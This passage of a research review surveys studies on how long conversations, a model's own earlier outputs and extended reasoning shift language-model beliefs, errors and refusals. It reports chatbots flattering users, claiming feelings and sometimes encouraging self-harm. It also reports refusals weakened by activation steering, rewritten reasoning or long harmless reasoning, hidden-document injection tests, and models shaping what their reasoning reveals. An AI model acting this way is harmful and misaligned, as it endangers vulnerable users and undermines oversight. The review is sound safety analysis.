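Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's representations follow the role it is currently playing. Two other results support this. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers also added one turn to the chakra conversation, in which the user announced that this was an evaluation and the assistant criticized its earlier replies. The margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers, though not all the way. A single turn should not have restored so much if the conversation had steadily erased what the model knew.

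Who writes the replies does affect which conversations take place, because each reply influences what the user writes next. A replay fixes both sides, so it can show what state a conversation produces but not how likely a model and a user are to have that conversation.

### Stated views and behaviour after ten rounds

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured changes in what models say and do. They asked a model for its position, had it take part in a discussion or read a long text, and then asked again. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a task in which its choice of tool implied a position.

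In the debates, two models took opposite sides of a question for ten rounds. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. For the reading test, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often the four models that did both tests changed position.

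| Model | Stated view, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated view, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25% | 40% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 18% | 7% |

When the other model presented facts to persuade GPT-5 instead of debating with it, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 73% of cases. A model's stated view does not reliably predict its behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated view, and GPT-5 did the opposite.

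These percentages probably overstate how easily models' values change. Models often sample their words at random, so they may sometimes give a different answer just because the question was asked twice. The safety questions also used requests on which models already disagreed. A model that changes its answer to a borderline request might still give the same answer to a clear one.

Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds of persuasion from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' stated views changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour changed more as the conversations grew longer. A test of stated views alone would therefore have missed most of the effect of the later rounds. Reading conservative texts generally had more effect as the length rose from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive texts, views changed early or not at all.

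The researchers also tested which parts of a text caused the effect. For each question, they removed the 10 to 200 sentences closest to it in meaning. Removing them did not reliably strengthen or weaken the effect, so the researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. But an 80,000-word text has roughly 4,000 sentences, so removing 200 leaves about 95% of it, and much of what remains may still support the same position.

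### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that a model's drift over a long conversation settles at a stable level rather than growing without limit as turns accumulate.

They compared three small and medium-sized open models with GPT-4.1, which they used as an example of a model that keeps to its instructions. At each turn t, both models received the same conversation. The researchers then measured how much the tested model's probabilities q for the next token differed from GPT-4.1's probabilities p:

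Dₜ = Σ q(token) × log [q(token) / p(token)].

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The tested model gives each a probability of 0.5, and GPT-4.1 gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

In one task, the model had to keep to a formal style and a fixed length while the user increasingly asked for the opposite. In another, it played a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns generally lowered the divergence.

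To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ.

If b is negative, D tends to fall after high values, and its change is zero on average at D = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, −a/b was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

However, a negative b is weak evidence of a stable level, because random variation alone can produce it. For example, the invented series 10, 14, 12, 16, 14, 18 rises by 2 every two turns and could keep rising forever. Yet its fitted line has b ≈ −1.04 and puts the stable level at about 15, which the series has already passed. It is better evidence that the measured values stayed within a fairly narrow range, though ten turns of data can't show whether they would still do so after a hundred.

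Dongre and colleagues measured "context drift", where a model loses track of its task, which they distinguish from drift in its values or intended behaviour. A model could change its moral views while still following its instructions perfectly, or lose track of its task without changing its views. Their result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that models kept drifting in therapy conversations, but it shows that drift need not accumulate in every kind of conversation.

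### Conversations with people who came to harm

Simulated conversations of 10 or 15 turns are short compared with those of some real users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm linked to a chatbot. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

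The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages. In 37.5%, they described the user or the user's ideas as very important. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. In the 69 messages where users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

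These numbers come from people who came forward because they felt harmed, many of them through a support group. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how common such conversations are. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who were not harmed, so we cannot tell which of the chatbots' behaviors were specific to these cases.

The researchers could not read every message, so they used a model to label them. They checked 560 of its labels against their own, and the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some labels, such as whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two of the researchers checked by hand every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, so the count of 69 is more reliable than most of the others. It still misses any messages the model failed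 to flag.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long conversations, because the effects of safety training can partly wear off as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but much later in the same conversation give a reply that breaks OpenAI's rules. The admission carries weight because OpenAI can study far more conversations than outside researchers can. But OpenAI published no data with the statement, so we don't know how large the effect was or at what length it began.

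Newer models seem to do better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. It did not give the rates before and after, so these figures do not show how often the models still fail.

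### Does length cause the drift?

Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They describe this as a correlation, and it could have several explanations. Affectionate replies may keep users talking, or long conversations may make chatbots more affectionate. It may also be that neither affects the other, and lonely users both talk for longer and look for affection.

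The calculation also cannot show whether romantic messages came before or after the conversations grew long, because it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages after it, compared with 10 in a 20-message conversation, just because its conversation is longer. The result mostly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, wherever they occur.

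If long conversations do cause unsafe replies, they could do so in more than one way. The earlier text might push the model away from its usual character, as in Lu and colleagues' case studies, in which case it should have less influence. Or the earlier text might have too little influence. OpenAI's 2026 update aimed to help ChatGPT notice when signs of distress earlier in a conversation make a later, ordinary-looking request dangerous. A model that misses this connection may be in much the same state as if it had received the request on its own.

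An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the model the same last message alone, after the real conversation, and after an equally long but harmless conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the number of earlier turns, but they did not try harmless turns of the same length.

In one log from Moore and colleagues' study, a user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. The chatbot went along with it and claimed that the message had changed its behaviour. This is only an anecdote, and the user kept revising the text, but it suggests that a prompt written at the end of a long conversation can bring back some of the same behaviour at the start of a new one, without another long exchange.

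## Do a model's own earlier outputs pull it further the same way?

Once a model has made a mistake, refused a request or taken up a certain style, that text stays in its context and can make the model more likely to do the same again. Researchers have found this feedback in arithmetic, trivia questions, refusals and open-ended conversation. Often, though, the model settles into a narrow range of behaviour and stays there instead of moving further and further.

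### Past mistakes make new ones more likely

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task in which each step is easy. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

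Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which could have been due to either the growing context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

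With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but got worse when it contained errors, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning.

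Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability as in-context learning. Models learn in training to write the most likely continuation, and after a series of wrong sums, that may well be another wrong sum. The errors don't have to come from the model. The researchers wrote them in this experiment, and in the replay experiment in the previous section, pasted replies had much the same effect as the model's own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that models also did worse when a user suggested a wrong answer. When the mistake was in an earlier assistant message, repeating it five times instead of once lowered performance by at least a further 14%.

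### A constant error rate against a rising one

Suppose two models each work for 100 steps. The first has a 1% chance of making a mistake at every step. The second also starts at 1%, but each mistake in its context adds 2 percentage points to its chance of making a mistake at later steps.

| | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without any mistake | 37% | 37% |
| Average number of mistakes per run | 1.0 | 3.1 |
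| Average number in runs with at least one mistake | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Average error rate at step 100 | 1% | 7.1% |

The first row is the same for both models because self-conditioning can only begin after a first mistake, so the chance of a perfect run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for each. A test that counts only perfect runs would therefore not distinguish between them. A short test would not either, because the second model's average error rate grows by 2% of its own value at each step and is still only 1.2% at step 10.

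The second model's runs vary widely, which the averages don't show. More than a third have no mistakes, while in others an early mistake leads to a long series of them. If a model fails badly after 100 steps, the cause may be one unlucky early step, and a new attempt may have no mistakes.

### Thinking helps, but not with every task

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the models reason before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

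The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The models also no longer had their reasoning from earlier turns in context, so they thought about each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers read did not refer back to the earlier answers. Just asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed.

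Reasoning models are more vulnerable when they have to work with an earlier attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 88% to 82%. The strongest models lost little or nothing on some of the other tests. But most open models still became substantially less accurate when they were told that the solution was wrong.

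One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote new solutions that were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it. So a model can still partly follow an approach after being told that it failed.

These wrong solutions came from a set of strong open models, often not the one being tested. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead made independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

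### Shortening the history

If earlier output causes the errors, removing some of it should reduce them. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns in context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model ran without failing. This task suits the method unusually well because the model needs only its latest total and the next word.

Harder tasks require more of the history, but shortening it can still improve performance. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models in eight simulated environments, including mazes and online shopping. Qwen3-8B scored 54 on average with the full history, 65 when given only the latest six rounds, and 69 when the researchers let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cleared all but the last round.

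Wan and colleagues also found that as the context grew, a larger share of attention went to the model's earlier replies, while the share that went to the user's messages stayed about the same. Tokens in a new reply attended especially strongly to tokens at similar positions in earlier replies, such as the tenth token to those around the tenth position, as if the model were filling in a template. This is consistent with imitation, but an attention pattern alone can't show that imitation caused the low scores.

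A model's earlier replies still have some use. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations and used GPT-5 to judge the results. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved the quality of the next reply while using about an eighth of the context. Removing the replies made quality slightly worse, because users sometimes refer back to them. In one case, the full history caused a bug. A user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method, and the model carried over a setting that belonged to the first.

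### Which parts of a long task fail?

Self-conditioning is only one of several ways a long task can fail. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, with thinking mode off and its own answers kept in context. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to say so instead of copying and adding. Serval ran the task 20 times and scored each part separately.

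- The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in copying and adding stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5% per step, although a moderate increase is possible.
- The rate of errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The last increase had two sources. The model missed repeats of codes it had seen 150 or more steps earlier, which by design could occur only late in the task. It also reported new codes as repeats, once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. Self-conditioning was probably not the main cause, because the error rate still rose when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. However, that check relied on only five late errors.

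Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers and let the task continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, although every record was still in its context. This mistake persisted because each count was built on the last, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes made a model more likely to get a new sum wrong.

The two problems may need different remedies. When a message before each record stated the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run. In a related test, Serval caused counting errors by putting irrelevant text before every record, then gave a single reminder after the first error. The count recovered and stayed correct to the end in only 4 of 15 runs.

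### Refusals can carry over too

Feedback might also preserve behaviour that developers want. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusal and two kinds of failure, hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy (going along with the user). They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B on two question sets for each behaviour. For each model and set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, ordering the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar.

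To measure carryover, they added two probabilities:

T = P(behaviour | behaviour last time) + P(no behaviour | no behaviour last time).

If the previous answer makes no difference, T is 1. Any excess over 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after an answer that showed it than after one that didn't. On one set of harmful questions, for example, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer that wasn't a refusal. They therefore repeated a non-refusal 70% of the time, so T is 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59, and the refusal rate was 59 percentage points higher after a refusal.

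By this measure, refusal carried over far more than the other behaviours. But similar questions tend to get similar answers anyway, so a model may refuse two very harmful questions in a row without the first refusal influencing the second. Carryover largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but shuffling would have had the same effect if most of the carryover came from the similarity of consecutive questions.

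In a further test that addresses this problem, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama's answers to the same questions after different earlier behaviour. The third column of the table applies the calculation above to their results.

| Behaviour and question set | Increase with similar questions in a row (average of three models) | Increase with the question held fixed (Llama only) | Angle between average activations |
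|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 points | 17 points | 43–67° |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 points | 5 points | 34–54° |
| Sycophancy, user gives the right answer | 33 points | 20 points | 15–28° |
| Sycophancy, user gives a wrong answer | 14 points | 13 points | 23–28° |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 points | 3 points | 10–12° |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 points | 3 points | 6–14° |

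Refusals still made further refusals more likely, but much less so than the first comparison suggests. With the question held fixed, sycophancy carried over at least as strongly as refusal. Feedback from a model's own outputs can therefore help keep it safe, but these results are no evidence that feedback preserves refusals better than faults.

The last column comes from the models' activations. Simhi and colleagues took the activation at the first token of each answer, in a layer 85% of the way through the model. They averaged these activations separately for answers that did and did not show the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with higher values of T (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations turned through only 77% of the angle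 on average. The researchers call this a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for a model to leave its current behaviour.

These results have simpler explanations. After shuffling, the angles were about as large as before but carryover was weak, so a large angle alone does not produce strong carryover. The incomplete turn may arise because models tend to switch on borderline questions, whose activations would lie between the two averages with or without a history. The study also did not compare these activations with those from single questions. Models both refuse and comply in reply to short prompts, so a model "trapped" in refusal may well be in a region that short prompts also reach.

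The researchers could not test refusal in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, because filters outside the models block some harmful requests. For the other two behaviours, T ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, similar to the values for the open models.

### Moving far can still mean ending in few places

Suppose a computer repeatedly halves a number and adds 10. Starting from 0, it produces 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and 19.4. Starting from 100, it produces 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5. The second sequence has moved almost 80 from its start, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 100 to about 3 because both are approaching 20. An attractor is a value or set of values that a repeated process approaches from many starting points.

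How far feedback moves a model is therefore a separate question from how many different outcomes it can reach. A long run may take a model far from its usual behaviour and still lead to the same few outcomes almost every time.

Repeated paraphrasing is a simple case. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase each result in turn, for 15 rounds. The models mostly alternated between two versions, even though a sentence can be reworded in many ways. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, alternated between calling the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, a "safeguard" and a "protection", and left most of the sentence unchanged.

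The researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. The models also assigned higher probability to their wording as the rounds went on. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched between four models or between different instructions. It also appeared in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth.

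Some of this narrowing comes from the method, since the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round. Sampling words more randomly gave more varied results. The cycle also arose without a long context, since each round needed only a short prompt with the latest version of the sentence.

### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

A stranger attractor appeared when Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". According to the model's system card, a report Anthropic published with its release in May 2025, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200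 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had been given a task, in some cases a harmful one. In one test, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing Buddhist terms. This shows both effects of feedback, because the conversation moved far from its starting subject and ended on the same subject as the unguided conversations.

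The outcome depended on the conversation being long. When the copies could end it at any point, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had typically discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not gone on to the spiritual exchanges.

A common explanation is that each copy responds to the other's enthusiasm with slightly more of its own, so a small initial tendency grows. This is plausible, but Anthropic reported no experiment to test it. Its evidence is the text alone, so we don't know what happened to the activations. Lu and colleagues found that steering other models far from their usual assistant character made them write in a mystical style. This suggests a possible link, but nobody has shown that Claude's activations move similarly. Newer Claude models may be less prone to the pattern. *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report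 on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour.

### Do other models have attractors?

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar patterns in a wider range of models. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for and the other against. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

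A small, separate program converted each reply into a text embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. No activations were measured, so the results describe regions of text, not of the models' internal states. Two replies can have similar embeddings even if the models that wrote them were in very different states.

When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started out alike and then separated, with each model heading for its own region. Ko and Geiping gave each model a separation score:

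score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies / spread of the model's own final replies.

The spread is the average squared distance from the model's own mean. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but this formula cannot give a score below 1. If two models both end half of their debates at −1 and half at +1 on some scale, each has a spread of 1. The squared distance between a reply from one and a reply from the other is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 2. Both models therefore score 2, even though they end in exactly the same places. Gemini Flash's 4.08 may well reflect real separation, but scores below 2 are hard to interpret.

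Other results in the study are more convincing. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with different random draws, the models ended in similar regions again. The models still separated when both copies were neutral participants instead of opponents. The regions also matched recognisable habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, and Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative.

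The models' opinions did not generally become more extreme. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own typical level of support for the statements instead of moving steadily towards one end of the scale. If feedback always amplified a model's initial tendency, its opinions should have kept moving.

Conversations ended in different places when models debated a different model instead of themselves. The two models' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Models that debated Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation.

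## What does long reasoning do to a model's refusals?

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. This reasoning could make refusals more reliable, because the model can use it to notice that a request is harmful and apply its rules. It could also weaken refusals by filling the context with other material. Researchers have found that more reasoning usually helps models follow clear rules, but that it has had mixed effects on how they respond to harmful requests, and that long reasoning about something harmless can weaken a refusal.

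### The reasoning text can hold part of a refusal

Before it answers, a reasoning model may write something like "this would help someone commit fraud, so I should decline". Its activations during the answer then depend on those words as well as on the request. The model may therefore still refuse if a researcher steers the activations away from refusal but leaves the words in the context.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, an open model that learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. They chose 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. From a separate set of requests, they derived a refusal direction by Arditi and colleagues' method, then steered the model in the opposite direction. They then ran the model in four ways:

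- **Reasoning fixed.** The model reasoned without steering. The researchers kept this text, turned steering on, and had the model write only the answer.
- **Reasoning removed.** The model answered under steering without reasoning.
- **Reasoning rewritten.** The model wrote both its reasoning and its answer under steering.
- **Reasoning swapped in.** The researchers replaced the original reasoning with the text written under steering, then turned steering off for the answer.

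| Reasoning in the context | Steering during the answer | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The last row is the best evidence here of how text can store internal state. With steering off, the model computes all its activations from the tokens, so the 48% can only come from the change in the text. Steered activations almost surely lie outside the set that prompts can reach, but the text a model writes under steering is made of ordinary tokens, and anyone who can edit the model's reasoning could paste it in. So a temporary change to a model's internals can have a lasting effect through the text the model wrote at the time.

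Compliance fell from 94% to 48% when steering stopped, so the rewritten text preserved only part of the effect. Steering and the rewritten text also seem to reinforce each other. Steering alone overcame 39 refusals and the text alone overcame 48. Even with no overlap, that would total only 87, compared with 94 when the researchers combined the two. The gap is small, though, and the classifier that labelled the answers matched human labels on only 86% of 50 test responses.

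Yang and colleagues did not report what the model does with neither reasoning nor steering, so the swap result does not separate the effect of adding new reasoning from the effect of removing the old. If removing the old reasoning would have been enough to make the model comply with 30 of the requests, for example, the new reasoning would account for only 18 of the 48. The 70% figure has the same problem. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek-R1 models gave fewer harmful answers when they could not reason at all, which suggests that removal alone does not usually cause compliance. But Yang and colleagues had picked requests that their model refused after reasoning, so their model may have behaved differently on those requests.

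The experiment used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other models and may not occur in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It is also unclear which parts of the reasoning text affect whether the model refuses. The researchers noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethics and the steered reasoning left ethics out, but they did not check this across all samples or test whether deleting the ethical passages would lead to compliance.

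### How often does reasoning change the outcome?

The swap shows that replacing a model's reasoning can affect whether it refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) suggests that in ordinary use, reasoning may rarely change the outcome. The researchers studied four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the activation at the first reasoning token whether the model would end up refusing. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier scored the refused one higher 84 to 95% of the time. The first token itself was a poor predictor, so the activation held information that the token did not.

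The reasoning may still affect whether the model refuses. The classifier may succeed because the early activation predicts what the model will write, and that text then helps produce the refusal.

Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If q is the share of answers that refuse, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven of eight refuse, the value is 0.44. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2.

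To see what later reasoning does, the researchers looked for places where the text switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. They found these switches in 15 to 34% of the reasoning texts, then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The switches that did make a difference nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text.

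Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests. When it did change the outcome, three of the models complied with more requests, harmful and harmless alike, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, and no model became better at telling the two apart.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score refusal while reasoning models worked through harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the score stayed high until the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and refusals became more common.

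The classifier was trained on harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so a high score may mean only that the model recognises harm, not that it is about to refuse. Weakening a small set of attention heads cut harmful answers to below 10%, so either way the information was still present during the reasoning and the models could still use it.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal such states. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

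### Long harmless reasoning weakens the refusal signal

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measured how a model's refusals change when it reasons at length about something harmless. They worked mainly with Qwen3-14B and first checked that its refusal direction affects behaviour. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it reduced compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

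They then gave the model contexts that each contained the same puzzle and a request that was harmless, openly harmful or harmful in disguised wording. They cut off the reasoning about the puzzle at different points to get six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. At the last token of the input, they measured the activation's projection onto the refusal direction and called this projection the refusal component.

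For both kinds of harmful request, the refusal component fell as the reasoning grew longer, most in the later layers. It changed little for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The harmless requests serve as a control, because a general weakening of all activations should have affected them too. The control is imperfect, because their refusal component is presumably low to begin with and has less room to fall.

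The refusal component is low even though the context contains a harmful request, which is unusual. A low component is not a new state in itself, because a short harmless request also produces one.

Zhao and colleagues also divided the attention that the last token of the response gave to the harmful part of the prompt by the attention it gave to the puzzle. This ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. They call the effect "refusal dilution", but dilution alone would not lower the ratio. Suppose the harmful words have a total attention weight of 20 and the puzzle has 40. If the reasoning adds 940, their shares of attention fall from 33% and 67% to 2% and 4%, but the ratio is still one half. Later text cannot change the activations at earlier tokens, so the ratio can fall only if the last token attends differently. Perhaps, after thousands of tokens of reasoning about the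 puzzle, the last token still attends to information relevant to it.

The researchers also selected the attention heads in which the ratio fell most clearly as the reasoning got longer. Removing six of these heads weakened the refusal component more than removing six random ones. This shows that the selected heads support refusal, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning weakens refusal through them.

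A separate test of behaviour gave the model s1-32B 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when its reasoning was cut to almost nothing, 51% with its normal reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The different prompt may explain part of the last increase. None of these experiments compared harmless reasoning with equally long reasoning about whether to refuse, so they do not show whether the length or the subject of the reasoning caused the effects.

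### More reasoning helps with clear rules

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports the opposite view, that reasoning makes models more robust. The researchers varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while attackers tried to make them break a rule. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything in a marked part of the prompt. The attacker filled that part with examples of wrong answers, as in many-shot jailbreaking. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more.

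The study also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to break its content rules without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each reasoning level, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
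| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

With 20 successes per level, the average number of attempts has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is therefore fairly clear, but the differences among the middle three are not.

For harmful requests, more reasoning made the models more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but it hardly helped against an automated attacker that kept rewriting a request until it worked. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result mostly to ambiguity in the rules, which longer reasoning cannot resolve. For instance, it is debatable whether a model breaks a rule by giving general information about how people have plagiarised in the past.

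Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison with 12 open models. They controlled reasoning length directly, making a model answer when it reached its limit and adding "Wait" to keep it going when it stopped early. The table gives approximate results for some of these models.

| Test | Model | Where a failure counts | Resisted with 100 tokens | Resisted with 16,000 tokens |
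|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | QwQ-32B | Answer | 35% | 75% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | QwQ-32B | Answer | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Answer | 70% | 70% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 90% | Under 20% |

In the first two tests, the prompt included a rule about what the model must not do, and longer reasoning helped the model follow it. Longer reasoning made no clear difference on harmful requests.

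### Which conditions separate the results?

Whether people can see the reasoning changes what counts as a failure. If each token of reasoning has a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that a text of L tokens does so somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

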